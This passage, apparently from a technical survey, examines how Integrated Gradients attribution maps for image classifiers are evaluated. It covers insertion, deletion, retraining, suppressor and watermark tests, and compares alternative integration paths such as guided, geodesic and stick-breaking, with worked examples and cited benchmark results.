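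The smaller variance doesn't necessarily make the map clearer, because the weighting shrinks the signal too. In a linear model, such as the three-input sum they tested, every credit is halved. The typical size of the noise falls only to about 58% of what it was, so it is about 15% larger relative to the credits. The noise in real networks may also be correlated between points, as the house finch example suggests. If it were identical at every point, it would halve along with the credits in a linear model, and the map would be just as noisy as before.

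Giving more weight to images near the photograph does not solve the problem of off-distribution images. Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients weights images this way, but at (0.75, 0.25) it gives (0.375, 0) for model A and about (−0.125, 0.167) for model B, so the two maps still disagree. No choice of weights would make them agree, because equal credits for pixel 1 would require all the weight to be at the baseline, while equal credits for pixel 2 would require a weighted average position of α = 0.8.

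## What tests of attribution quality show

Models A and B, from the previous section, agree on every real image but get opposite attribution maps. Most tests of attribution maps can't expose this because, like integrated gradients, they run the classifier on images outside the data. Sundararajan and colleagues raised that objection in 2017, but researchers still compare attribution methods mainly by adding or removing pixels and measuring how the classifier's score changes.

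Other tests use artificial images in which the researchers chose the pixels that determine the label. In these tests, dependence between pixels causes both Integrated Gradients and other attribution methods to give some credit to the wrong pixels. At least some of that misplaced credit would remain whichever path Integrated Gradients used.

### Adding and removing pixels

The insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and adds the photograph's pixels in order of credit, highest first, while recording the model's score. The deletion test starts with the photograph and blanks out pixels in the same order. The result of each test is the area under the curve of the model's score against the fraction of pixels changed. A good attribution map should make the model's score rise early in insertion and fall early in deletion, so a high insertion score and a low deletion score are better.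 DiffID is the insertion score minus the deletion score. Kim and colleagues use it because subtracting should cancel distortions that come from altering the image.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Integrated Gradients scored 0.256 on insertion and 0.097 on deletion with the classifier ResNet18. Its DiffID was therefore 0.159, compared with 0.104 for gradient times pixel value. With VGG16, the DiffIDs were 0.240 for Integrated Gradients and 0.188 for gradient times pixel value. On photographs of pets, Integrated Gradients reached 0.379 with ResNet18 and 0.526 with VGG16. The network and the photographs affect the score at least as much as the method does, so scores are mainly useful for comparing methods on the same network and photographs.

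Interaction can make insertion and deletion favour different rankings. Suppose pixels 1 and 2 duplicate each other and pixel 3 acts alone:

F = 0.6(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂) + 0.4x₃

At (1, 1, 1) with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Pixel 3 should go first in deletion, because removing only one of the duplicates changes nothing. In insertion, a duplicate should go first, because either one raises the output by 0.6 on its own. Integrated Gradients ranks the pixels 3, 1, 2, which gives the best possible deletion score, 0.57. The same order gives an insertion score of 0.63, while 1, 3, 2 would give 0.70. Conflicts like this may partly explain why *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) ranks Integrated Gradients fifth of 17 methods on insertion and 14th on deletion.

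DiffID resolves the conflict in favour of an equal split. After k steps, it compares the score of an image that has only the k top-ranked pixels with the score of an image that has all the others. An interaction between two pixels counts in full if both are in the same image, and adds nothing to the difference between the scores if they are in different images. Giving each pixel half of the interaction always produces the same difference. So if a model contains only single-pixel terms and products of two different pixels, and black is both the baseline and the replacement value, ranking pixels by their Integrated Gradients credits gives the best DiffID. DiffID therefore can't detect that a map fails to show an interaction between two pixels. This result doesn't hold for interactions among three or more pixels, which probably matter more in photographs.

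Dependence between pixels causes a different problem. For the real image (0.75, 0.25), the opposite maps of models A and B both have a DiffID of 0.375, the best possible for each model. Model B's map gets this score partly because the model outputs 1.5 for (0, 0.25), an image that breaks the rule that the two pixels add up to 1. The test and the map rely on the same kind of unrealistic image, so a high score is not evidence that the map describes the model's behaviour on photographs.

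### Retraining and filling in

As Kim and colleagues describe it, ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", replaces the top-ranked pixels in every image with a mean value and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The further the new network's accuracy falls, the better the ranking. Because retraining makes the altered images familiar and the network learns to treat the replacement values as uninformative, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information.

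But the retrained network isn't the one the map describes, and this matters when pixels are dependent. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are equal in every image and the original model uses only pixel 1. A correct map gives pixel 1 all the credit. If we remove pixel 1 and retrain, the new network can get the same information from pixel 2, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the correct map scores no better than one that credits an empty corner.

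ROAR accounts for more of the interaction between pixels, since the new network can learn any combination of the remaining ones. If the label is the exclusive-or of two pixels, removing either one reduces accuracy to chance. Integrated Gradients gives a blank map when both pixels are bright, and this map would score badly because it ranks the two pixels no higher than irrelevant ones.

Removing pixels can also leak information. If a map picks out a bird and the test paints those pixels grey, a network can learn to recognize the bird from the grey silhouette. ROAD, short for "remove and debias", makes the outline harder to see by filling each gap with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, plus a little noise, and it needs no retraining. Unlike most removal tests, it uses the dependence between pixels to choose the replacement values, although a bird with a smooth patch in the middle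 is still not a natural photograph. Like the other removal tests, it uses a single ranking of pixels, so it can't measure which ones work together.

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) compared tests of attribution quality on artificial data. A simple network's gradients on this data line up with the true difference between the classes, so the good explanations were known. ROAR and ROAD failed to rank the explanations correctly, but the paper's own coordinate-invariant test succeeded. This fits the earlier point that pixels are only one way to describe an image. A classifier may respond to a pattern spread thinly over many pixels, and removing a few of those pixels hardly disturbs the pattern.

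### Information curves and object outlines

Softmax information curves start with a heavily blurred photograph and restore its pixels, beginning with those given the most credit. They plot the label's probability against the amount of information in the partly restored image, usually estimated from its compressed file size. An attribution map does well if the probability recovers while the image still contains little information. Accuracy information curves use the same images but plot how often the classifier gets the label right.

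Blurring preserves some of the dependence between neighbouring pixels, so the test images may be less strange than ones with black gaps. Measuring information instead of counting pixels also reflects how little a second patch of plain sky adds to the first. But sharp pixels on a blurred background are still unusual, and the test still restores pixels in a fixed order that ignores their interactions.

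The result also depends on how researchers measure information. *Strengthening Interpretability* computed both curves twice, once with an entropy estimate and once with MS-SSIM, a measure of visual similarity. It used only photographs that the classifier labelled correctly, which left between 33,000 and 39,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, depending on the network.

Overlap tests compare the attribution map with a box or outline around the object, without altering the photograph. Kim and colleagues used boxes from ImageNet and outlines drawn by SAM 2, a model that separates objects from their surroundings. They measured how much the highlighted area overlaps the object. They also ran the "pointing game", which checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies on the object.

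Overlap tests avoid off-distribution images, but they measure how well a map matches the region a person marked as the object. If cows usually stand on grass, a classifier may use the grass to recognize them, and an accurate map will score lower for showing it. A drawing of the cow's outline would score well whatever the classifier used. Overlap also depends only on where the attribution falls, so it doesn't measure how the pixels combine.

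A benchmark in *Playing the network backward* (2026) shows how much the choice of test matters. Integrated Gradients was somewhat better than the plain gradient at finding the object, with 0.635 against 0.556 on one of the benchmark's localization scores, where SmoothGrad got 0.789. On a faithfulness score, where lower is better, Integrated Gradients (6.28) and the plain gradient (6.33) were nearly equal, with largely overlapping error margins.

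### Why suppressors receive credit

Stefan Haufe and colleagues have built several tests with known answers, focusing mainly on suppressor variables. These are features that contain no information about the label but help a model cancel noise in informative features. *Scrutinizing XAI Using Linear Ground-Truth Data with Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2022) found that most of the methods tested on such linear data couldn't distinguish important features from suppressors.

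Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a minimal example:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Here s is the signal and d is a disturbance, such as glare that falls equally on two pixels. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. If s = 0.5 and d = 0.3, the pixels are 0.8 and 0.3, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives them credits of 0.8 and −0.3. The credits add up to 0.5, which correctly matches the model's output. But pixel 2 contains only glare, and it would have 27% of the total in a picture of absolute values.

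Real disturbances rarely match so exactly. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, analyse a case in which pixel 1 contains the label plus noise and pixel 2 contains only noise. Write σ₁ and σ₂ for the sizes of the two noises and c for their correlation. From their formula for the best linear classifier, the ratio of its weights is

w₂ / w₁ = −c × σ₁ / σ₂

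If the noise in the two pixels has equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, pixel 2 gets a weight of −0.8 for every 1 on pixel 1. Subtracting 0.8 times pixel 2 from pixel 1 reduces the noise variance to 36% of its original value. If the noise were uncorrelated, pixel 2 would get no weight. The map therefore reflects dependence in the data, which the model learned in training.

Neither model has any interaction, so a curved path wouldn't remove the credit from the glare.

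A defender of Integrated Gradients can reply that pixel 2 deserves its credit. If we brighten it by 0.1 and leave pixel 1 alone, the output falls by 0.1. Covering pixel 2 would break the classifier, and a map that gave it zero credit would hide that risk. The dummy axiom doesn't require a zero here, because the model uses the pixel. On this view, the map correctly describes the model, and the mistake is to read it as showing where the evidence for the label lies.

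The reply correctly describes what the method computes, but misreading the map can still do harm. Gjølbye and colleagues describe a model that predicts epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to cancel noise. A map that highlights both regions is accurate about the model, but it could lead a doctor to think both are diseased. Their remedy, PatternLocal, uses the training data, which Integrated Gradients does not, to estimate how each feature varies with the model's local response. In the two-pixel example, it gives pixel 2 a score of zero because the glare is unrelated to the recovered signal.

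When the model also contains interactions, the suppressor's credit does depend on the path. Gjølbye and colleagues consider three features, s₁ + d, s₂ − d and the suppressor d, with a label that depends on the sign of s₁s₂. The product (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) recovers s₁s₂. With s₁ = 1, s₂ = 0.5 and d = 0.4, Integrated Gradients from zero gives the features 0.35, 0.05 and 0.10, so the suppressor gets twice as much credit as the second feature, which carries half of the signal. The suppressor gets −0.16 if the path changes it first and 0.36 if the path changes it last. Changing the path can therefore make the error larger or smaller, but nothing about these paths favours giving the suppressor zero credit.

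### XAI-TRIS

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended this work to images whose labels depend nonlinearly on the pixels. Each image contains one or both of two four-block shapes, a T and an L, on a background of uncorrelated noise, smoothed noise or natural photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels dependent, so background pixels near a shape share noise with the pixels inside it. A model can then use those background pixels as suppressors.

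There are four kinds of label. The table's last column applies to the best possible classifier on uncorrelated Gaussian noise, with its log-odds as the score.

| Condition | Content of the image | Best classifier | Can the path change the credits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | A T or an L, each in its own fixed place, added to the background | A weighted sum of pixels | No |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes, multiplied by the background | A weighted sum of squared pixels | No |
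| Shape | A T or an L in any place and any of four orientations | Combines pixels | Yes |
| Exclusive-or | Both shapes, each added or subtracted; the label depends on whether the signs match | Combines the two shapes | Yes |

Integrated Gradients does better in the exclusive-or condition than on the exclusive-or function with a black baseline, where it produced a blank map. Clark and colleagues use a baseline of zero, which in this condition lies midway between an added shape and a subtracted one. If a model outputs the product of the two signs, Integrated Gradients gives each shape half of the credit.

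The benchmark has two measures. Precision is the fraction of the true pixels that are among the pixels with the most credit, regardless of sign. Earth mover's distance is the work needed to move the credit onto the true pixels, as if the credit were a pile of sand, so it penalizes credit just outside a shape less than credit on the far side of the image. Clark and colleagues subtract the normalized distance from 1, so a perfect score is 1.

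Both measures assume that the network uses the whole shape, but a network may need only two blocks to tell a T from an L. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore add importance mass error, the fraction of absolute credit that falls outside the true pixels. This measure doesn't penalize a map for leaving out part of the shape.

XAI-TRIS shows the results for Integrated Gradients in each condition as box plots, without giving the numbers. Overall, the attribution methods didn't highlight the shapes consistently. Edge detectors, which ignore the model completely, did better in some conditions, partly because the shapes have sharp edges.

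Two later studies suggest that dependence between pixels causes some of the failures. *The effect of whitening* tested 16 methods, including Integrated Gradients, on 8 by 8 versions of the images. Average precision was lower on smoothed noise than on uncorrelated noise. Clark and colleagues then retrained the networks on whitened images, which had been linearly transformed to remove the correlations between pixels. The best transformations raised the scores almost to those for uncorrelated noise, and the maps from Integrated Gradients became more concentrated. However, the gains varied between methods and networks, and retraining on whitened images changes the model as well as the dependence.

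In the exclusive-or condition, Gjølbye and colleagues changed the dependence between pixels more gradually, moving in steps from uncorrelated to smoothed noise while keeping the strength of the shapes fixed. Every method they tested except PatternLocal got worse as the noise became smoother.

The additive condition helps separate the effects of dependence between pixels from the effects of the path. Even with smoothed Gaussian noise, the best classifier's log-odds are a weighted sum of pixels, so the choice of path cannot change the pixels' credits. The classifier still gives weight to background pixels whose noise is correlated with the noise in the shapes. Any credit on those pixels comes from the model's weights, which Integrated Gradients reflects correctly.

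### Artificial lesions

Gjølbye and colleagues also used real brain scans with three to five artificial lesions in each. The network's task was to classify the lesions as compact or irregular. Lower is better on both measures in the table. The last two columns count only regions with importance above 0.9 on a normalized scale.

| Method | Earth mover's distance, all credit | Importance mass error, all credit | Earth mover's distance, top regions | Importance mass error, top regions |
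|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |

Over whole maps, Integrated Gradients was the best of the nine methods on both measures, but only about 11% of its credit fell on the lesions, roughly twice the edge detectors' share. PatternLocal came second to last. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that counting only the top regions is more realistic. When only those regions are counted, PatternLocal has the lowest earth mover's distance. Integrated Gradients still has the lowest mass error, but that error has a standard deviation of 0.428. Its strongest credits are sometimes on the lesions and sometimes entirely elsewhere.

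Several other benchmarks use masks of this kind. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) describes CLEVR-XAI as a set of rendered three-dimensional scenes with questions and a mask of the relevant objects for each question. *XAI-Units* (2025) uses images of simple shapes and measures the fraction of absolute credit that falls on the shape or within a narrow border around it.

*XAI-Units* also illustrates how all these image tests can penalize an accurate attribution map. For tabular data, it supplies handmade models, so the correct attributions follow from the model itself. Its image networks, however, learn from data, and the mask shows only which pixels contain the shape. A network may use pixels outside the shape, and a map that correctly highlights them will score lower.

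### The watermark test

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether maps can reveal that a network relies on an irrelevant clue. They created three training sets from 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the confounded set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced set, half of each did, and the third set had no watermarks.

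The networks trained on confounded photographs clearly used the watermark. They ranked a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time on photographs like those in their training set, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common on both animals. A useful map should therefore assign more attribution to the watermark in these networks than in the others.

The credit given to the watermark area depended mostly on whether the test photograph had a watermark. That area typically got about twice the average credit per pixel when the watermark was present, whether the network had learned from confounded or balanced photographs, and about the average when it was absent. For Integrated Gradients, the presence of a watermark explained 64% of the variation in the ratio of the area's credit to the average, and the choice of training set explained 2%.

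Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how much an area stands out. They repeated the experiment with inverted pixel values, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white. Integrated Gradients then assigned less attribution to the watermark than to the same area in images without it, at least for networks trained on the confounded and balanced sets.

The watermark made pixels brighter, so the distance factor in the Integrated Gradients formula may explain this reversal. With the usual baseline of zero, brighter pixels are further from the baseline under the normal encoding and closer to it under the inverted one. Inverting the encoding while leaving the baseline at zero amounts to replacing a black baseline with a white one. Affine scale invariance guarantees the same credits if the baseline image stays the same, so for a given classifier the reversal would come from the change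 of baseline, not from the straight-line path.

The conclusion that the maps hardly reflect the model may also be too strong. Clark and colleagues took absolute values before averaging, so a watermark that raises the score for "dog" can look the same as one whose effects cancel. Networks trained on balanced photographs may use marked pixels as suppressors. Networks that never saw a watermark may also respond to one, since their performance fell slightly on marked photographs. But the experiment fairly tests the common practice of looking for bright areas in a map and inferring that the network has learned to rely on them.

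*Feature salience* also casts doubt on the lesion results. Artificial lesions can stand out from the surrounding tissue, so a method that favours conspicuous areas may score well without describing the network any better.

### Whether any test isolates the path

To show that the straight-line path causes a poor attribution map, a test has to change the path and keep the model, baseline and scoring the same. Kim and colleagues did this by running Integrated Gradients and four other path methods on the same networks, all from a black baseline. But they used photographs, for which nobody knows the correct map.

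The image tests with known answers compare Integrated Gradients with edge detectors, plain gradients and methods such as LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered images. These differ from Integrated Gradients in much more than the path, so the tests can't isolate the path's effect. The most similar method in the lesion test was GradientSHAP, which also takes gradients along straight lines but adds random noise to the image. Its earth mover's distance over whole maps was 0.102, almost the same as the 0.101 for Integrated Gradients.

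Niwarthana and colleagues tested a change of path on simulated genetic data where the correct answer was known. The straight line did clearly worse only when the genetic variants interacted. Michiels and colleagues also have a synthetic benchmark with known causes, but their method keeps the path straight.

The XAI-TRIS images would suit a similar experiment, with several paths run from the same baseline in both the additive and exclusive-or conditions, on uncorrelated and smoothed backgrounds. The path should make almost no difference in the additive condition, which provides a control, but it could make a large difference in the exclusive-or condition. The results would show how much of the misplaced credit depends on the path and how much comes from suppressors that the network uses.

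## Paths that let pixels move at different rates

Several methods drop the rule that every pixel covers the same fraction of its distance at the same time. Most of them use the model's gradients to decide which pixels move first, and one sets the timing at random. None of them models how pixels vary together in photographs. In an additive model, every path from the same baseline gives the same credits, so a new path can only change how a method divides the credit for interactions.

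### How Guided Integrated Gradients chooses its path

*Guided Integrated Gradients* blames noisy maps on steep gradients along the straight line. Its ideal path would minimize the total credit that pixels gain and lose on the way, ignoring signs:

Σᵢ ∫₀¹ |∂F(γ(t))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ'(t)| dt

Finding this path would require the model's gradients at every possible image, so the method takes a greedy shortcut:

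1. Start at the baseline and compute every pixel's gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not reached their final values, pick the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move only these pixels towards their final values. Each one gains credit equal to its movement times its gradient.
4. If they all arrive before the step has covered its share of the total distance, move the next 10% as well.
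5. Recompute the gradients and repeat until every pixel has arrived.

Halfway along this path, some pixels have reached their final brightness and others are still black, whereas the midpoint of the straight line is a dimmed copy of the whole photograph.

Suppose a method always moves the pixel with the smallest gradient, and the model is x₁x₂ with a black baseline and pixel brightnesses of 0.8 and 0.2. Both gradients are zero at first, so both pixels start to brighten, and pixel 1 brightens faster because its final brightness is higher. Pixel 1's gradient, x₂, is now smaller than pixel 2's gradient, x₁, so pixel 1 continues alone to 0.8. Pixel 2 then brightens with a gradient of 0.8 and is credited with almost all of the model's output of 0.16. Integrated Gradients would give each pixel 0.08.

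The division can also change abruptly. If both pixels have brightness 0.8, they stay level and get 0.32 each. If pixel 2 is at 0.79 instead, it gets practically all of the 0.632 and pixel 1 gets almost nothing. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) attributes such jumps to the method's all-or-nothing selection of pixels. In the paper's tests, however, slight changes to a photograph altered the guided maps less than the straight-line maps on all six ImageNet classifiers. Relative to the size of the map, the changes were smaller for the guided maps on only two.

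An unrestricted guided path can stray far from the straight line, into images even less like photographs. *Guided Integrated Gradients* therefore adds anchors, points on the line that the path must pass through. Twenty anchors split the line into 21 segments, and the method runs separately on each. More anchors bring the map closer to that of Integrated Gradients, but they make it more likely that an anchor lands where the gradients are steep.

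### Symmetry without linearity

*Guided Integrated Gradients* proves that its method preserves symmetry. If swapping pixels i and j never changes the model's output, their gradients are equal whenever the pixels have equal values. If the two pixels also have the same baseline value and the same final value, they start out equal, so the method selects both or neither, and when it selects both, it moves them at the same speed. They therefore stay equal along the whole path and get equal credit.

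This does not contradict the proof that only the diagonal preserves symmetry when every pixel goes from 0 to 1, because that proof applies only to paths chosen without using the model. The proof takes a fixed path and then constructs a test model on which the path divides credit unequally. Guided Integrated Gradients uses the model to determine its path, and on the test model that path would keep the two symmetric pixels together.

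This flexibility breaks linearity. At brightnesses 0.8 and 0.2, the guided method gives credits of about (0, 0.16) for the model x₁x₂ and (0.8, 0) for the model x₁. Linearity requires (0.8, 0.16) for their sum, x₁x₂ + x₁, but the method gives (0.96, 0). In the sum, pixel 2 has the smaller gradient at the start, so it moves first and receives no credit. Adding a term that involves only pixel 1 therefore moves all the credit for the interaction from pixel 2 to pixel 1.

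### The results from 2021

The table shows how well the maps in *Guided Integrated Gradients* matched regions that people had marked. All the maps use a black baseline, and a score of 0.5 is chance level.

| Images and network | Straight line | Guided, no anchors | Guided, 20 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.629 | 0.705 | 0.691 |
| ImageNet, Inception | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.696 |
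| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.669 | 0.711 | 0.706 |
| Open Images, ResNet | 0.557 | 0.630 | 0.624 |
| Retinal photographs, Inception | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.863 |

On the 165 retinal photographs, the guided method without anchors did worse than an edge detector, which ignores the model and scored 0.643. Adding anchors more than made up for this, so the best path on these images stayed fairly close to the straight line.

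Attributions that agreed better with outlines did not always agree better with the model. On Open Images, a large collection of everyday photographs, the straight line scored 0.694 on softmax information curves, while the guided path scored 0.634 without anchors and 0.734 with 40 anchors. Averaging ordinary Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad improved localization more than changing the path did, reaching a score of 0.773 with Inception on ImageNet.

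The guided method also did better than straight lines on the paper's round-trip test, described earlier, where any credit left over at the end of the trip is error. With Inception, the mean squared error was 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the guided method and 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ for straight lines.

This is good evidence that guided paths encounter fewer erratic gradients in trained networks, but they don't remove path dependence in general. On the earlier round trip for x₁x₂, from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1) and back, the guided method makes the same error as straight lines, because only one pixel changes on each of the first two legs and the two pixels' gradients are equal on the way back.

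### Geodesic Integrated Gradients

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* replaces the greedy rule with a geometric one. It measures distance between images by how the model responds, using the model's Jacobian, which for a single output is just the list of its gradients. A small step δ from image x has length

|∇F(x) · δ|

Geodesic Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a geodesic, which is a shortest path under a measure of length based on the model's output. The length of a small step is, to a first approximation, the amount by which the output changes, so the length of a whole path is the total rise and fall of the output along it.

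Many different paths satisfy the definition. No path can be shorter than |F(x) − F(x')|, and every path on which the output never reverses direction has exactly this length. For 2x₁ + x₂, the straight line from black is a geodesic, and so is a path that brightens the pixels one after the other. The paper acknowledges that geodesics are not unique where the model is flat, but they are also not unique wherever there are at least two pixels.

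In practice, the two approximations choose the path, and both penalize steep gradients in every direction:

- For inputs with few features, the method samples many points and links each to its nearest neighbours. The cost of a link is its ordinary length times the size of the gradient along it. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the cheapest route from baseline to input.
- For images, the method starts with the straight line and adjusts its points by optimization. One term pushes them away from steep regions and another holds them near the line. If the first term is too weak, the result is ordinary Integrated Gradients.

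A path found by optimization can take a pixel outside the range between its two endpoint values. A pixel that is black in both the baseline and the photograph can brighten and darken again along the way, and so get credit. In the paper's photograph of black jets, the jets get almost no credit on the straight line, but the geodesic method highlights them. However, as described earlier, paths that double back can give negative credit to a pixel that never lowers the output.

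The paper also proposes a new axiom, no-cancellation completeness:

Σᵢ |Aᵢ| = |F(x) − F(x')|

Under the axiom, the absolute values of the credits must add up to the size of the output change, so large positive and negative credits can't cancel each other. The paper states a theorem that a path satisfies this axiom if and only if it is a geodesic.

Additive models contradict both halves of the theorem. For 2x₁ − x₂ with input (1, 1) and a black baseline, the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the straight line, so the line is a geodesic. But the credits are 2 and −1, and their absolute values add up to 3, while the axiom requires 1. For 2x₁ + x₂, the credits are 2 and 1 on every path, so the axiom holds even on paths that double back and are not geodesics. The error in the proof is the assumption that a geodesic always runs parallel to the gradient, since a path that did so would usually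 not reach the photograph.

The axiom is also questionable as a goal. Pixel 2 lowers the output of 2x₁ − x₂, but a map that satisfied the axiom could not give it negative credit while giving pixel 1 positive credit. The axiom would also rule out the retina maps in which the rim of a lesion raised the score and the interior lowered it.

The experiments are separate from the theorem and more encouraging. In the first, a small network learned to tell apart points in two interlocking crescents. The network's output was nearly flat except at the boundary, yet the credits from the straight-line path varied widely among points with almost the same output. The test ranked points by the total size of their credits and checked whether the top half belonged to the class being explained. Over a range of noise levels, the nearest-neighbour version scored 0.531 out of a maximum of 0.6, against 0.487 for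 Integrated Gradients and 0.299 for random credits.

The second experiment masked the most highly credited pixels in 100 photographs and measured the fall in the classifier's probability. The average fall was 0.27 for the geodesic method, 0.21 for Integrated Gradients and 0.16 for random credits. Each geodesic map took about 14 minutes, compared with about a second for the straight line, so the paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores.

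### Averaging over random schedules

*Beyond Single Path Integrated Gradients for Reliable Input Attribution* (Jeon, Jeong and Choi, 2023) proposed averaging credits over many random paths. Its method, stick-breaking path integration, gives each pixel its own schedule. To make a schedule, the method breaks a random fraction off a stick of length 1, then a random fraction off what remains, and so on. Each piece gets a random time between 0 and 1, when the pixel jumps by a fraction of its total distance equal to the piece's length.

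A concentration parameter controls the sizes of the pieces. When it is large, the stick breaks into many tiny pieces, every pixel moves almost steadily, and the path approaches the straight line. When it is close to zero, nearly the whole stick is one piece, so each pixel switches to its final value at a single random moment. The pixels then switch in a random order, and averaging over random orders gives Shapley-Shubik. Changing the parameter therefore moves the method between the two main answers from cost sharing. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), the credits are near (1, 0) when the parameter is large and near (1/2, 1/2) when it is close to zero.

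Unlike guided and geodesic paths, stick-breaking paths do not depend on the model. No pixel reverses direction, and all pixels' schedules come from the same distribution. The average attribution over these paths therefore satisfies linearity, completeness, the dummy axiom and symmetry preservation.

The spread of a pixel's credit across paths is zero in an additive model, so a large spread is a sign of interaction, which an ordinary map does not show. Jeon and colleagues use the spread to draw a second map, which shows the probability that each pixel's credit exceeds a high threshold.

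On ImageNet with Inception-v3, stick-breaking raised the insertion score from 0.243 to 0.704 and lowered the deletion score from 0.066 to 0.051. In a remove-and-retrain test on small images in ten classes, removing the 10% of pixels ranked highest by stick-breaking cut the retrained network's accuracy to 31.0%, compared with 39.7% for Integrated Gradients and 38.9% for the guided method.

Some of this gain may come from averaging itself. Jeon and colleagues did not include SmoothGrad, which also averages but keeps each path straight. The large improvement in insertion may also partly reflect the test itself, which starts from a blurred photograph and may favour smooth maps. FullGrad, which is not a path method, scored 0.558 on insertion, but its deletion score of 0.175 was far worse than that of Integrated Gradients.

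### Gains without a new path

Two other methods show that changes unrelated to pixel order can produce similar improvements. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) changes the path and the baseline together. It starts from the photograph and chooses a reference image from another class. It then alters the photograph step by step so that the network's internal representation of it approaches that of the reference. The altered images form the path, and the last one is the baseline.

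On ImageNet, IG² raised the localization score from 0.536 to 0.805. To separate the two changes, Zhuo and Ge ran an experiment on maps of faulty semiconductor wafers:

| Path | Baseline | Localization | Score when adding pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Black | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Straight line | From IG² | 0.845 | 0.842 |
| Guided | From IG² | 0.781 | 0.819 |
| IG² | From IG² | 0.849 | 0.898 |

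Nearly all of the improvement in localization came from the baseline. The path mattered more when the test added pixels in order of credit. With the new baseline, the guided path did worse than the straight line on both measures.

Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients, from Myana and colleagues, changes only how each step's output change is divided among the pixels. IDGI, described earlier, divides it in proportion to squared gradients. The new method gives pixel i the share

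exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the pixel's gradient and τ controls how evenly the shares are spread. The shares add up to 1, so completeness still holds. But no share is ever exactly zero, which violates the dummy axiom. For the model 2x₁ at the input (1, 1), with the recommended τ = 3, pixel 2 gets about 0.42 of the total of 2, although the model ignores it.

With the classifier ResNet101, the method raised the overlap with object outlines from 0.078 to 0.162 and made the maps thousands of times less sensitive to small changes in the photograph. The lower sensitivity is partly a product of the method's design, because a larger τ pushes every map towards equal credit for all pixels. When the method uses the straight line, the pixels still all move at the same rate.

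### Later tests of the guided path

Guided Integrated Gradients is the only one of these methods that several other groups have compared with the straight line. Higher scores are better on every measure except deletion, where lower is better.

| Comparison | Network | Measure | Straight line | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | Inception-v3 | Insertion | 0.243 | 0.255 |
| Jeon and colleagues | Inception-v3 | Deletion | 0.066 | 0.061 |
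| Zhuo and Ge | Inception-v3 | Localization | 0.536 | 0.599 |
| Zhuo and Ge | Inception-v3 | Added pixels | 0.476 | 0.545 |
| *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* | ConvNeXt | Probability drop | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Myana and colleagues | ResNet101 | Deletion | 0.388 | 0.577 |
| Myana and colleagues | ResNet101 | Overlap | 0.078 | 0.045 |

The most recent results are the least favourable to the guided method. Myana and colleagues found it worse than the straight line on deletion, overlap and accuracy information curves for all six of their ImageNet classifiers, but better on insertion for two. Results on photographs of pets were mixed, with the guided method producing better accuracy information curves for four of five networks and better deletion scores for three. It also took about 20 times as long per step, because each step depends on the one before, so software can't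 process them together.

The advantage reported in 2021 therefore doesn't carry over reliably to newer networks and other measures.

### The model's surface and the data

When a curved path scores better on some measure than the straight line from the same baseline, the straight line has divided the credit for interactions less well by that measure. The result does not show that dependence between pixels was the reason. The guided and geodesic paths respond to the model's gradients, so two neighbouring pixels can move at very different times even if they are equally bright in every photograph.

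Stick-breaking draws each pixel's schedule independently, so its paths treat pixels as independent in a more literal sense than the straight line does. From a black baseline, the straight line preserves the brightness ratios between neighbouring pixels, and random schedules destroy them. Stick-breaking still scored much better than the straight line, which is even stronger evidence that breaking up related pixels is not the main cause of poor scores.

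The earlier models, A = x₁ and B = x₁ + 8x₂(1 − x₁ − x₂), show how a guided path can seem to correct for dependence. At (0.75, 0.25), the straight line from black gives the two models opposite maps, but the guided path gives both (0.75, 0). In model B, pixel 1 has the smaller gradient and moves first, while x₂ = 0 keeps B's extra term at zero. When pixel 2 then moves, the extra term rises and falls back to zero, so pixel 2 receives zero attribution.

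If we replace the 8 in model B with 0.5, the two models still agree on every real image, and the dependence between the pixels is unchanged. But pixel 2 now has the smaller gradient, so it moves first. The guided credits are about (0.66, 0.09), which is further from model A's map than the straight line's (0.70, 0.05). The coefficient therefore determines whether the guided path brings the two maps closer together or moves them further apart, even though it has no effect on model B's output for any real image.

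## Paths that keep related pixels together

The guided and geodesic paths use the model's gradients to determine which pixels change first, while stick-breaking chooses the order at random. Other methods base the order on the photograph itself, or on a second network trained to model what photographs look like. On these paths, a pixel's brightness depends on other pixels as well as on its own starting and final values. Some of these paths score much better than the straight line, but most of those designed to stay closest to real photographs do not.

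### From blurred to sharp

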